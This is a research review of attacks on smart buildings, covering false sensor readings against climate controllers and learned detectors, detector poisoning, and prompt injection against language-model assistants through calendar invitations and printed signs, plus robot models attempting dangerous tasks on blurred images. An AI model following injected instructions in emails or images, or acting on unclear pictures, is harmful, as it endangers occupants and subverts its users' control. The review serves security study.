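Some buildings supply air according to how many people are in each room, because people give off heat and carbon dioxide. If the sensors report 47 people in an entrance hall that contains 30, the hall gets too much air. In *BIoTA*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2021) built a tool that searches for such false readings.

The simulated controller checks whether the readings make sense together. No room may contain more people than its capacity, and the total across all rooms must equal the number who entered through the secure entrances. The temperature and carbon dioxide readings must also agree with the amount of air the controller has just supplied. BIoTA expresses these rules, the attacker's goal and the list of sensors the attacker can alter as mathematical constraints. A solver then finds readings that satisfy all the constraints or shows that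 none exist.

Haque and colleagues simulated attacks using a year of occupancy data from a commercial building and a week from a research apartment in Stockholm. They filled gaps in the records with generated data. The simulated attacker knows the weather, the building's layout, where the occupants are, the control program and the checks.

In one example, the attacker alters the sensor data so that 17 people in a room called Warhol appear to be at the entrance. The total number of people is still correct, so no alarm goes off. The entrance receives 56 per cent more air than it needs, and Warhol gets less than a tenth of its proper supply. The goal is to raise energy use by 5 per cent, but the published figures show an increase of only 3.2 per cent. In the apartment, moving two people in the data from the living room to the kitchen and bathroom raises energy use by 12 per cent.

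An attacker who altered the readings of all four zones of the commercial building at every ten-minute step could add at most $304 a year to its energy costs at a wholesale electricity price. Without access to the laboratory's sensors, the maximum fell to $17. Access to only one zone was useless because changing its readings would make the total across zones wrong. The October attack, which required no knowledge of who was in which room, cost one French supermarket more than €200,000.

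False readings could do more damage to comfort. When the attacker aimed at poor air quality, carbon dioxide in the laboratory exceeded 1,900 parts per million for almost 38 per cent of the time it was occupied, compared with a target of 1,000. But occupants may notice an attack, whatever the controller's checks show. Even the energy attack on Warhol lowered the temperature there from 24 to 17 °C, and somebody would probably complain. Some of the simulated values are also impossible, so the comfort results are rough estimates at best. In one scenario the kitchen's carbon dioxide falls to 156 parts per million, although outdoor air contains about 400 and ventilation cannot bring a room below that.

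The solver helps an attacker find an attack faster than it helps a defender rule one out. With 16 zones, the solver took 62 seconds to find a workable attack and 40 minutes to establish that an attack was impossible. An attacker could finish the search within one ten-minute step.

*Building Intelligence with Layered Defense Using Security-Constrained Optimization and Security Risk Detection* (Sun, 2024) reports similar attacks on a widely used set of 28 fault-detection rules for air-handling equipment. Under one rule, when all the air entering the equipment comes from outside, the air in the mixing box should be about as warm as the air outdoors. A larger difference suggests a faulty sensor. Engineers build some tolerance into such rules to avoid false alarms, and an attacker can keep false readings within that tolerance.

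In simulations, an attacker who intercepted the messages between sensors and equipment raised power consumption by up to 55 per cent while keeping the rooms comfortable and triggering none of the alarm's rules. Those rules were all written by hand, so an attacker can evade an alarm even when it has no learned components.

### A home with a learned alarm

*SHATTER* (Haque, Ngouen and colleagues, 2023) added a learned detector to a simulated smart home. For each resident and room, the detector learns which combinations of arrival time and length of stay are usual. A resident who enters the bedroom at 10 pm, for example, might normally stay six to eight hours. Plotted by arrival time and length of stay, the usual visits form clusters, and the detector raises an alarm if a new visit falls outside all of them. The researchers drew a polygon around each cluster so a solver could treat the detector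 as one more set of constraints.

The attacker was assumed to know everything about the home, its control program and its detector, and to be able to read and alter the sensor readings. The attacker could not tamper with the controller, the fans or the vents. The data came from two real houses with two residents each. Sensors had recorded the residents' movements every minute for a month.

The attack works mainly by falsely reporting that residents are in the kitchen. Cooking produces heat, so conditioning the air for one person there costs about 20 times as much as in the bedroom. Each false visit has to start and end at times that fit the resident's habits. The table gives the energy cost for the month. House A's normal cost was $245.

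| Attack and alarm | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| BIoTA's attack, hand-written rules only | $776 | $519 |
| SHATTER's attack, DBSCAN detector | $550 | $300 |
| SHATTER's attack, K-means detector | $745 | $455 |
| SHATTER's attack, DBSCAN detector, attacker has half its training data | $461 | $133 |

Detectors based on DBSCAN and K-means, two clustering methods, flagged between 60 and 100 per cent of BIoTA's false readings, so the attacker had to use ones that raised the bill less. The learned alarm still missed enough for House A's bill to more than double, but the attacker did less damage than with hand-written rules alone. In this experiment the attacker already had access to the sensors, and the learned component was an obstacle rather than the way in.

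K-means detected BIoTA's attacks better than DBSCAN on three of the four datasets, but it allowed more expensive attacks when the attacker adapted to it. Haque and colleagues explain that K-means puts every recorded visit into a cluster, including unusual ones that DBSCAN discards. Its clusters therefore cover a wider range of visits. BIoTA's false visits were still far enough from normal for K-means to detect, but SHATTER could place false visits within that wider range.

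A detector's score against a fixed set of attacks can therefore be a poor guide to its security. *Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection in Heating, Ventilation, and Air Conditioning* (Feng and Nekouei, 2025) reports high accuracy for a more elaborate detector on simulated attacks. This does not show how much harm an attacker who had studied the detector could still do.

The DBSCAN detector would also raise too many false alarms for everyday use. In the tests, 17 to 38 per cent of its alarms were false, depending on the resident. Attacks on a real home would be much rarer than in the test data, so nearly all its alarms there would be false. Haque and colleagues expect the detector to improve with more than a month of data.

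The attacker could raise costs further by using inaudible voice commands to switch on appliances in empty rooms. This added about $125 a month in House A and $60 in House B when the attacker had access to all four zones, but only $34 and $5 with access to two. Protecting some of the sensors can therefore greatly reduce the damage, even if the attacker reaches the rest.

The researchers also built a 1:24 scale model home, using LED bulbs to simulate the heat from people and appliances. In an experiment based on one hour of data from House A, they altered the sensor messages on the model home's network, and energy use rose by 78 per cent. This confirms that false messages can drive real fans, but the model home had no residents who might notice the cold, and it lacked the thick walls of a real house.

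### Learned access policies

A vendor could replace the programmed rule at the staff door with a model trained on past access decisions. The model would use metadata, meaning records about people and rooms, such as a person's department and current project. The computer scientists Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu have studied attacks on such models. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (2022) describes these attacks as attempts to obtain permissions by altering the metadata of users or resources. It also raises the possibility that someone could delete metadata to influence the decision.

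Suppose a contractor can edit the "current project" field in his own staff record. He changes it to a refrigeration project, and the model lets him into the plant room because it has learned that people on such projects often need to go there. This is evasion, but he has much less freedom than someone designing an adversarial pattern. A staff record may have 20 fields, most with a short list of permitted values, and he can probably edit only a few.

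A programmed rule that relied on the project field could make the same mistake, but an administrator could read the rule and see that it relies on a field anyone can edit. The model may combine that field with 19 others in a way that is hard to trace. Few buildings are likely to face the problem soon. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* neither expects nor recommends that learned models replace conventional access control right away.

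### Moving the baseline

If the cooling plant's anomaly detector keeps updating as the equipment ages, an attacker can poison the updates, much as a stranger can shift a face reader's stored template. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov, 2010) analyses this kind of attack mathematically. The detector in the paper accepts any reading within a fixed distance of a centre, which it recalculates as new readings arrive. In the paper's model, the attacker knows the algorithm and the training data, and can add readings but not change old ones. The attacker adds false readings that are close enough to the centre to be accepted, and each one moves the centre towards the reading the attacker eventually wants to pass as normal.

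*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, gives the rule for a detector that keeps only its latest n readings. When a new reading x replaces an old one xᵢ, the centre c moves to:

c + (x − xᵢ)/n

A simpler detector shows how quickly such an attack can work. Suppose the plant's chilled water averages 7.0 °C, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 0.2 °C. After each reading, the detector moves its mean 5 per cent of the way towards that reading:

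new mean = old mean + 0.05 × (reading − old mean)

The detector raises an alarm if a reading is more than three standard deviations (0.6 °C) above the current mean. The attacker always sends a reading 2.9 standard deviations above that mean, so no alarm goes off. Each update raises the mean by 0.05 × 2.9 = 0.145 standard deviations, or 0.029 °C. After 69 updates, the mean has risen by ten standard deviations.

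| Updates | Mean | Alarm level | Next false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 °C | 7.60 °C | 7.58 °C |
| 1 | 7.03 °C | 7.63 °C | 7.61 °C |
| 10 | 7.29 °C | 7.89 °C | 7.87 °C |
| 69 | 9.00 °C | 9.60 °C | 9.58 °C |

The water's actual temperature could now be 9.5 °C without setting off the alarm. The attack takes a little over an hour if the detector updates every minute, and ten weeks if it updates once a day.

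This calculation assumes that the standard deviation stays at 0.2 °C and that every reading is false. If the detector also updated the standard deviation with a weight of 5 per cent, the false readings would increase it as well as the mean, and the attacker would need only about 17 updates. But if every second reading were a true 7.0 °C, the true readings would pull the mean back, and the mean would never get more than about 2.9 standard deviations above its starting point.

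An engineer can detect the shift by fixing a reference period, such as the first month after an inspection, and comparing new readings with it. The alarm level then stays at 7.60 °C, so the attacker's second reading, 7.61 °C, sets off the alarm. The engineer could instead keep the moving baseline and add an alarm that triggers when its mean drifts more than one standard deviation from the reference, which would happen at the seventh update. Normal ageing of the plant will eventually trigger these alarms too, and somebody then has to inspect the plant before choosing a new reference period.

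More complicated detectors can be harder to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual poisoning of autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce normal readings and raise an alarm when they reproduce new ones badly. The number of poisoned readings needed rose almost in proportion to the size of the attack and depended strongly on how much training data the detector had. On an artificial wave-shaped signal, two poisoning methods succeeded when the attack was at the bottom of the wave, but neither could make the detector accept any significant attack at the top.

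### Heated thermostats and magnets

A sceptic could argue that an adversarial shirt is just a more elaborate way of fooling a sensor, which people have always been able to do. A warm lamp held near a thermostat makes the cooling run, and a magnet placed against a simple door contact can make an open door register as closed. Neither trick requires an intrusion or a learned component. Haque and colleagues mention in *BIoTA* that researchers physically attacked the temperature sensor of an infant incubator in a way that also prevented its alarm.

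One reason to distinguish attacks on learned components from conventional attacks is the number of inputs an attacker can exploit, though this difference is much larger for cameras and face readers than for climate systems. A thermostat measures one number, which an attacker can only push up or down, so an engineer can list the possible results and set limits. A camera's model has too many inputs for that. SHATTER's detector, however, judged each visit by only two numbers. Readings from a physical plant also have to be consistent with one another, and *FEVA-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on learned intrusion detectors in industrial plants, covers altered inputs that remain physically plausible.

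A second argument is that an attack on one model may transfer to others. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) reports that, in simulations of a power grid, false readings made with limited knowledge of the system evaded detectors 78 to 89 per cent of the time on average, depending on the share of sensors the attacker controlled. Against the most resistant detector in each run, they still evaded detection 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 4 per cent for an older method. *Budgeted Adversarial Attack against Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) uses a substitute model to choose a few sensors to alter, and reports effective attacks on data from water systems and air-quality monitors.

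These results suggest that attackers may not need the complete knowledge SHATTER assumes, but they come from other kinds of installation. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues note in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* that little research has examined transfer between industrial detectors. Transfer is also a weak reason for calling these attacks new, because ordinary spoofing probably transfers better than most adversarial patterns. For example, a magnet works on every simple contact of the same type, and a lamp warms any thermostat.

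The remaining argument is that learned detectors are harder to inspect than conventional sensors. An engineer who knows how a door contact works can see why the magnet fools it and fit a type that also reacts to an unexpected magnetic field. Nobody can read a deep network's weights and list the patterns that will fool it, so a vendor who retrains it against one pattern cannot be sure that another will fail. However, some learned detectors are fairly easy to inspect, as SHATTER's polygons show. Readable rules can also leave large gaps. Sun's attacker raised power consumption by 55 per cent without breaking any of the 28 rules.

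There is therefore a good case that attacks on the loading-bay camera and the face reader are new, because these systems have too many possible inputs for anyone to check and no readable rule to correct. The case is weak for the cooling plant, where a small learned detector fails in much the same way as a hand-written rule with too much tolerance, and the attacker still needs either an intrusion or physical access to the sensors.

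## Experiments on language-model assistants that control devices

An attacker might be able to interfere with the office's cooling plant by sending an email, without tampering with its sensors or network, if the assistant that reads tenants' emails can also change set points. In 2025 researchers used a calendar invitation to open a window and switch on a boiler in a home. There appears to be no published attack of this kind on a language-model assistant in a commercial building, so the evidence comes from homes, cameras and robots.

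### Why a language model confuses data with instructions

When a facilities manager asks the assistant to summarize the day's emails, the assistant's software combines the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the emails into one sequence of tokens, and on a busy day strangers may have written most of that text.

Nothing in this sequence reliably marks whose words have authority. Developers put special markers between the sections and train the model on examples in which it follows the manager and ignores orders inside documents. The software can also remove copies of the markers from an email. But the model has only learned a tendency to respect the markers, and unusual wording can overcome it. For example, an email might appear to end halfway through and continue as a new message from the manager.

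Code injection also comes from mixing commands with data, but programmers know how to prevent it. Suppose tenants can search a room-booking database by surname. If the program pastes whatever a tenant types into a database command, a "surname" that contains a second command could delete every booking. A safer program first sends the command with a blank for the surname. The database's parser works out the command's structure before the surname arrives, so whatever the tenant typed can only fill the blank.

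The assistant can't keep an email out of the model, because the model has to interpret the email to summarise it. The model uses the same computation to interpret text and to follow instructions in it.

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe two further differences. Injected code gives the same result every time, while a model may follow an injected instruction once and ignore it the next time. SQL injection mostly affects the database, while an injected instruction can make the assistant use any tool it has permission to use. The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when it usually meant users manipulating a chatbot directly. In the indirect form, which followed in 2023, an attacker plants the text and the victim's assistant retrieves it.

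### The calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants on their own accounts. The attack on a home worked as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. Gemini's calendar agent, a component that handles calendar requests, fetches the titles and passes them to the main model.
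4. The title tells the model to wait until the victim says something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then to operate a device.
5. The victim thanks the assistant, and the main model uses the Google Home agent to open the window.

Similar invitations switched on the boiler and the lights. The attacker needed an ordinary computer and the victim's email address, but no expertise in machine learning. Users can set their calendars to accept invitations only from known senders, but this would not stop a colleague or a former friend.

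The delay helped the attack get past Gemini's safeguards. Only the main model could start another agent, so the calendar agent could not open the window itself, but its output still reached the main model. Brodt and colleagues explain that some assistants also fix their plan before they read outside material, so the material cannot add a step. A delayed instruction avoids this protection because the action happens during the next exchange, when the model makes a new plan.

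The paper lists 14 attack scenarios. Besides the three home attacks, they include deleting calendar events, locating the victim, starting a video call that shows the victim, and stealing the subject lines of emails. The count slightly overstates the number of new demonstrations, because another researcher had already demonstrated the disinformation scenario, and the paper describes phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of its other attacks.

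### How dangerous the researchers considered it

Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. The impact is the highest of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. For most of the attacks, the descriptions correspond to these scores:

- equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough;
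- expertise: 2, for someone with a computing degree;
- opportunity: 3, because the attack is possible at any time;
- knowledge: 2, because the attacker must know an email address;
- preparation: 3, for less than a day;
- user interaction: 2, because the victim only has to do something routine.

The six scores average 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". None of them measures how often Gemini followed the instruction, so "very likely" means that the attack is easy to attempt. The paper presents demonstrations but gives no success rate.

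Opening the window received the highest rating, "critical", because someone could then photograph the victim at home. The risk of burglary alone would have made it "very high", one step lower. The boiler and the lights were rated "high". Ten of the 14 scenarios (71 per cent) were rated "high" or above, although the paper gives 73 per cent.

The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare defences. In a response included in the paper, Google called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them on working products. Google said it had introduced more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, including device control, along with better filtering of suspicious links and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It also said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to test these defences. The published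 invitations probably no longer work, but the model still receives event titles and requests in the same sequence.

### What a network monitor would see

The path of the command suggests that a network monitor would have found nothing wrong, though Nassi and colleagues did not record network traffic. The victim had logged in to Gemini and linked it to Google Home, so when the model called the home-control tool, the tool used the victim's permissions. The window received a properly authenticated command from the usual service.

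The same would be true in the office, where a certificate check verifies only who sent a command, and the assistant did send it.

Other attacks on building controls leave more evidence on the network. Sending false temperatures over the KNX cable disturbed message timing, and the supermarket intruders changed settings unusually fast. A single set-point change by the assistant during working hours would produce neither sign.

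The best evidence would be in the assistant's records. If they include the conversation, the documents it retrieved and the tools it used, an investigator can see that the manager asked for a summary and the assistant then changed the cooling. The building's log might show only that the assistant changed a set point at 2:05 pm, as it often does.

### Printed instructions in front of a camera

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. Suppose the loading-bay camera sent its pictures to such a model, which wrote short descriptions for the guard. An intruder could attack the model with readable words instead of an adversarial pattern, by carrying a box printed with an instruction to report that the bay is empty.

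Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, tested printed instructions on ten models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude 3.5 and first Gemini generations. The attacker did not know what the user would ask but knew the system's name, Nova. In a preliminary test, four models followed a printed order addressed to Nova but ignored one addressed to Bob.

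To prepare an attack, the researchers had a language model write many candidate instructions. They pasted these into pictures at random positions and sizes, and chose the instruction that another vision model could read most reliably. They then looked for a place in the scene that a vision model would weight heavily.

In simulated streets and buildings, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 88 to 98 per cent of tests, depending on the task, but against Claude 3.5 Haiku in 16 to 35 per cent. The researchers also put a camera on a small ground vehicle and asked six models to navigate with it. The attack's overall success rates there were 80 to 98 per cent.

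With GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 93 to 30 per cent when rough ground blurred the picture. Darkness had little effect. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the attack succeeded only 3 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the model, although the paper describes it as robust to viewing angle.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if a chosen word, such as "stop", appeared anywhere in the model's answer. An answer that only reported the sign's text would also count, so the success rates may overstate how often the vehicle would have done what the attacker wanted.

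### Smart glasses and a stricter test

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed instructions in indoor scenes, took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses, and tested 12 models on six tasks. Their definition of a successful attack was stricter. In the navigation task, an attack succeeded only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the sign. Another language model judged the answers.

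The table compares success rates at different distances in the two studies.

| Model and test | 1 m | 2 m | Farthest distance tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, vehicle | 93% | 91% | 36% at 5 m |
| GPT-4o, glasses | 26% | 5% | 0% at 2.5 m |
| Claude Sonnet 4, glasses | 14% | 0% | 0% at 2.5 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, glasses | 50% | 43% | 29% at 2.5 m |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, glasses | 67% | 50% | 29% at 2.5 m |

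Two studies report success rates of 91 and 5 per cent for GPT-4o at 2 metres. Their different definitions of success probably explain part of this gap, but the tasks, the wording and the size of the signs also differed. A success rate from one study is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another camera, even with the same model.

Results also varied greatly between tasks. In bright photographs taken within 2 metres, Qwen3-VL-235B always followed the sign when asked to analyse a scene, give directions or judge whether a path was safe. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the wrong direction, but wrongly judged the path safe in 62 per cent of cases. Nearly all these rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each task used only about 26 photographs.

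Li and colleagues also tried signs that the wearer would be less likely to understand or notice, including some written in Chinese or German and some in fluorescent ink that appears only under ultraviolet light. But using a foreign language may make an attack less effective. In the vehicle study, GPT-4 Turbo followed instructions 98 per cent of the time in English but only 19 to 24 per cent in Chinese, French or Spanish.

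Their main defence, TaCo-Guard, finds the text in a picture and has a second language model score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction. It blurs any text that scores above 0.7 and passes the altered picture to the main model. This reduced the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B in the navigation task from 100 to 12 per cent, and against Claude Sonnet 4 in the safety task from 62 to 23 per cent. Unlike a filter that masks all text, TaCo-Guard should leave ordinary exit signs readable.

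TaCo-Guard checks for text that resembles an instruction, so it may miss a sign that gives false information. For example, a notice saying "Training exercise tonight" contains no instruction but might lead the loading-bay model to treat an intruder as harmless. Such a notice could also fool a human guard.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that text placed in view of a robot arm compromised GPT-4o in 27 per cent of 1,800 trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5 per cent. A control message that was friendly and contained no instruction never compromised any of them, so the content of the text mattered, not just its presence. More detailed user commands did not protect GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both were most vulnerable when the command spelled out rules for the task.

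### Letter size, blur and rotation

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured how the appearance of text affects whether a model follows it. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of black text on a white background, each 1,024 pixels square, and told four models to follow the instructions in each picture. The table shows how often the models complied.

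| Model | Typed text | 6-pixel font | 20-pixel font | 20-pixel, heavy blur | 20-pixel, rotated 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 0.3% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 1.2% | 18.0% | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 74.5% | 26.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 23.9% | 43.4% | 25.2% | 24.9% |

Compliance rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then stayed about the same. Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same 20-pixel test differed by up to five percentage points. The researchers describe Claude as less affected by rotation than Mistral and Qwen3-VL, but Claude's compliance rate also fell by more than half.

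They also compared each picture with its original text by converting both into lists of numbers. Models complied more often when the two lists were closer together. This suggests that blur and small letters protect a model mainly by making the text harder to read, and that they would do little against a large, clear sign.

The study measured whether models gave harmful answers, not whether they operated devices. The user told the model to follow the picture, and the researchers switched off the outer safety filters of the three commercial models. The percentages therefore do not apply directly to a sign a stranger puts in front of a camera, although the effect of letter size probably does.

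If the loading-bay camera covers a scene 10 metres wide and its software shrinks each picture to 1,024 pixels across, each metre spans about 100 pixels. A 10-pixel font then corresponds to text about 10 cm high. An instruction of 15 words, the maximum length in the smart-glasses study, would fill four lines, each a little over a metre long. That would fit on the side of a van but not on a badge. Smaller text would work if the software zoomed in or kept the full resolution.

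Typed requests worked much better on GPT-4o and Claude than pictures of the same words did. This is weak evidence that an email would work better than a sign for attacking the assistant. An email is also easier to deliver.

### Robots that cannot see the danger

Changing what a camera sees can also mislead a model, even without printed instructions. RoboSpoof, a test published by Robocurve, changed what robots saw in this way. Antipov (2026) reports in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* that the test used a real robot with two arms and three cameras, controlled in turn by two Claude models (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5), two OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

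The researchers gave each model five tasks that it should have refused once it saw the objects involved. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and making someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. In some trials the researchers blurred every picture, and in others they replaced the dangerous objects in the picture with harmless ones, so that the doll looked like an apple.

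| Pictures | Dangerous attempts | Share of 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 | 88% |
| Altered | 291 | 97% |

The result for altered pictures is less surprising than the result for blurred ones, since a person who saw only an apple would probably cut it too. With blurred pictures, the models could have stopped because they could not identify the objects. Four of the five still attempted the task in 97 to 100 per cent of blurred trials, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in 45 per cent.

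The bottles were empty and the electrical socket had no power. Another model judged whether the robot had attempted the task, and nobody checked the final positions of the objects. The percentages therefore measure dangerous decisions, not the chance of an injury.

Altering the pictures, as RoboSpoof did, is closer to false data injection. The paper did not test prompt injection, because the order came from the user. An attacker would need access to the video connection to alter the pictures, but a dirty lens could also blur them. The result matters for a building where an assistant uses a camera to check that a plant room is empty before starting a large fan, because somebody could get hurt if the model treats an unclear picture as an empty room.

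A model's caution in conversation is not good evidence of how it will behave when it controls devices. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared refusals in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot, and concluded that refusal in text does not carry over to robot control.

### How far injected instructions resemble malware

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages.

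| Stage | Conventional malware | Promptware |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A malicious program starts on a computer | An instruction enters the text the model works on |
| Privilege escalation | The program gains an administrator's rights | Wording overcomes the model's trained refusals |
| Reconnaissance | The attacker studies the target before entering | The injected text makes the model gather information after entry |
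| Persistence | The program survives a restart | The instruction stays in the assistant's memory or stored documents |
| Command and control | The program receives new orders | The assistant retrieves new instructions |
| Lateral movement | The program spreads to other machines | The instruction reaches other tools, applications or users |
| Action on objective | Theft, damage or control | The same, through the assistant's permissions |

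The last four stages closely resemble those of a malware attack. In the Gemini experiments, the instruction moved from the calendar to the home controls and then opened a window. Other researchers had shown that injected text could enter Gemini's long-term memory and affect later conversations. An owner who deleted only the original email would leave that text in memory.

The first three stages are less similar. Initial access does not require malicious code or a software flaw, because the model reads the email as part of its normal work. For privilege escalation, the attacker only has to overcome the assistant's training to refuse, and needs no new account or technical rights because the assistant already has them. This stage may be unnecessary in a building, since opening a window or changing a set point is an ordinary request that the model has no reason to refuse. Reconnaissance happens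 after entry rather than before it, so an attacker can begin with little knowledge of the building.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents. They report in their abstract that at least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages, but in their introduction they give the figure as at least 15. Either number shows that researchers or attackers can combine the stages, but a collection of prominent cases can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

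### From homes and robots to commercial buildings

An office assistant has the same basic weakness as a home assistant because it also receives instructions and outside text as one sequence. It probably reads more text from strangers, because tenants, contractors and suppliers have ordinary reasons to write to a facilities manager. If it processes each email on arrival, the attacker doesn't have to wait for someone to ask about the message. Nassi and colleagues expected attacks on assistants that work automatically like this.

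An assistant could also help an attacker who knows little about the building's controls. A conventional intruder has to work out which of several hundred numbered values is the cooling set point. An attacker using an injected instruction could ask for warmer offices on the third floor, and the assistant would find the right value. The same email might therefore work in many buildings with different equipment, whereas the commands in the supermarket attack depended on the type of controller.

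An attacker can also send many emails with little effort. If each email had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, 20 emails would give a 64 per cent chance that at least one worked. Presenting a printed face to the door reader 20 times would attract more attention. But a manager may notice 20 strange emails, and a filter that blocks one will probably block others like it.

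Other differences make the office safer. Its assistant may be allowed only to read temperatures, or its controllers may reject a set point outside a fixed range. The door system may be separate from the assistant. Many people in an office would notice an uncomfortable room, while a boiler in an empty home might run unnoticed for days.

The camera results apply less well to building security cameras. The cameras on the vehicle and the glasses viewed signs from at most 5 metres, usually from the front, while a security camera often looks down from a greater distance. Most building cameras also use detectors that only mark people or vehicles and cannot follow written instructions, so a sign becomes a threat only when somebody connects the camera to a vision-language model.

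Newer models may be harder to mislead than those used in the studies of printed instructions, such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. RoboSpoof used recent models, but it tested a different weakness.

Researchers could test a language-model assistant on an unoccupied floor. They could give it the permissions it would have in normal use, mix injected instructions into a month of real emails and count how many set points changed. They could also compare what the network monitor, the controller's log and the assistant's own records showed about each change.

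## Field tests, fraud cases and surveys of AI systems in use

Outside the laboratory, people have used photographs, masks and fake video to fool face checks for money or convenience. Patterns computed to fool a model have appeared mostly in demonstrations by researchers, artists and privacy campaigners, and there seems to be no confirmed burglary involving one. Either attackers have easier methods, or some succeed unnoticed.

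### The noRecognition project

Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, presented his noRecognition project at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026. The project generates patterns meant to stop detection software from recognising people and vehicles. TechSpot reports that he spent a year building the system at home and ran about 31 million tests. After each failed test, a program changes the pattern and tries again.

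The more patterns researchers test, the more will succeed only by luck. Suppose a useless pattern has a one in ten chance of hiding its wearer in any picture, and each test uses ten pictures. Among 31 million useless patterns, about 280 would hide the wearer in at least seven of the ten. Researchers therefore have to retest the best patterns on pictures they didn't use in the search.

Swearingen tests patterned garments that cover the whole body, according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the project's research. In simulation, the garments went undetected in 148 of 240 tests (61.7 per cent) with people who were new to the system. He also tests a plain black garment of the same size to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the body. The 61.7 per cent appears to be the rate before this correction, so some of it may not be due to the pattern.

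Reports of the project also differ on what the patterns defeated. TechSpot writes that they beat all 11 open-source detection algorithms that Swearingen tried. *DarkCogswell* lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. One of the person detectors came from a commercial camera's firmware. Fooling a face model would not help an intruder at the loading bay, where the camera only detects people.

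Swearingen himself made a narrower claim in Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He said he had beaten every model he tested but was still searching for one pattern that works across many models. An intruder who doesn't know which model a building uses would need such a pattern.

*The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that by 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters. Each garment is due to carry a pattern generated for one person, so a test of one garment would be weak evidence about another.

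### A wrapped car and a commercial camera

Swearingen and the YouTube car channel Donut Media also covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a number-plate camera made by the American company Flock Safety. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said in August. Donut Media's video came out a few weeks later, and Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes a more mixed result.

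| Car | Result |
|---|---|
| No pattern | Detected with more than 90% confidence |
| Pattern on the body | Still detected, at times with no apparent effect |
| Pattern on the body and windows | Camera did not trigger |

This is useful evidence because it involves a commercial camera and a real car. According to *The Camouflage Hoodie*, the pattern on the car's body failed even though Swearingen had taken apart the model file that Flock installs on its cameras. Most intruders lack that advantage. Carscoops explains that the camera also responds to details such as the wheels and the car's heat.

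The successful run is hard to interpret without a comparison. Covering the windows removes one of the features that make a car recognizable, so a plain wrap over the same area might also have worked. Carscoops mentions no such test and does not say how many times the team drove past in each condition. The covering also blocked the driver's view through those windows and would make the car memorable to any witness.

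TechSpot points out that a pattern does not stop a camera from recording the person or car. However, Swearingen told the makers of the video that a Flock camera saves no photograph if it is less than 75 per cent sure that it sees a vehicle. These statements can both be true, because a camera that records continuously keeps pictures of an intruder whom the model missed, while a camera that saves pictures only after a detection does not. For an investigator at the loading bay, this setting could matter more than the quality of the pattern.

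In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) calls the project's results promising but sees significant gaps between simulation and real use. *DarkCogswell* gives reasons for such gaps that are familiar from laboratory tests, including folds in the fabric and the loss of fine detail at a distance.

Other designers have met the same problem. In Two Six Technologies' *Physical adversarial attacks vs the sim to real gap*, an engineer describes making patterns from seven colours of duct tape. A program placed simulated two-inch squares of tape on a picture of a person until the detector no longer found the person. The engineer then built the design with real tape, but it was one of two unsuccessful attempts before a pattern worked.

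### Anti-surveillance clothing on other cameras

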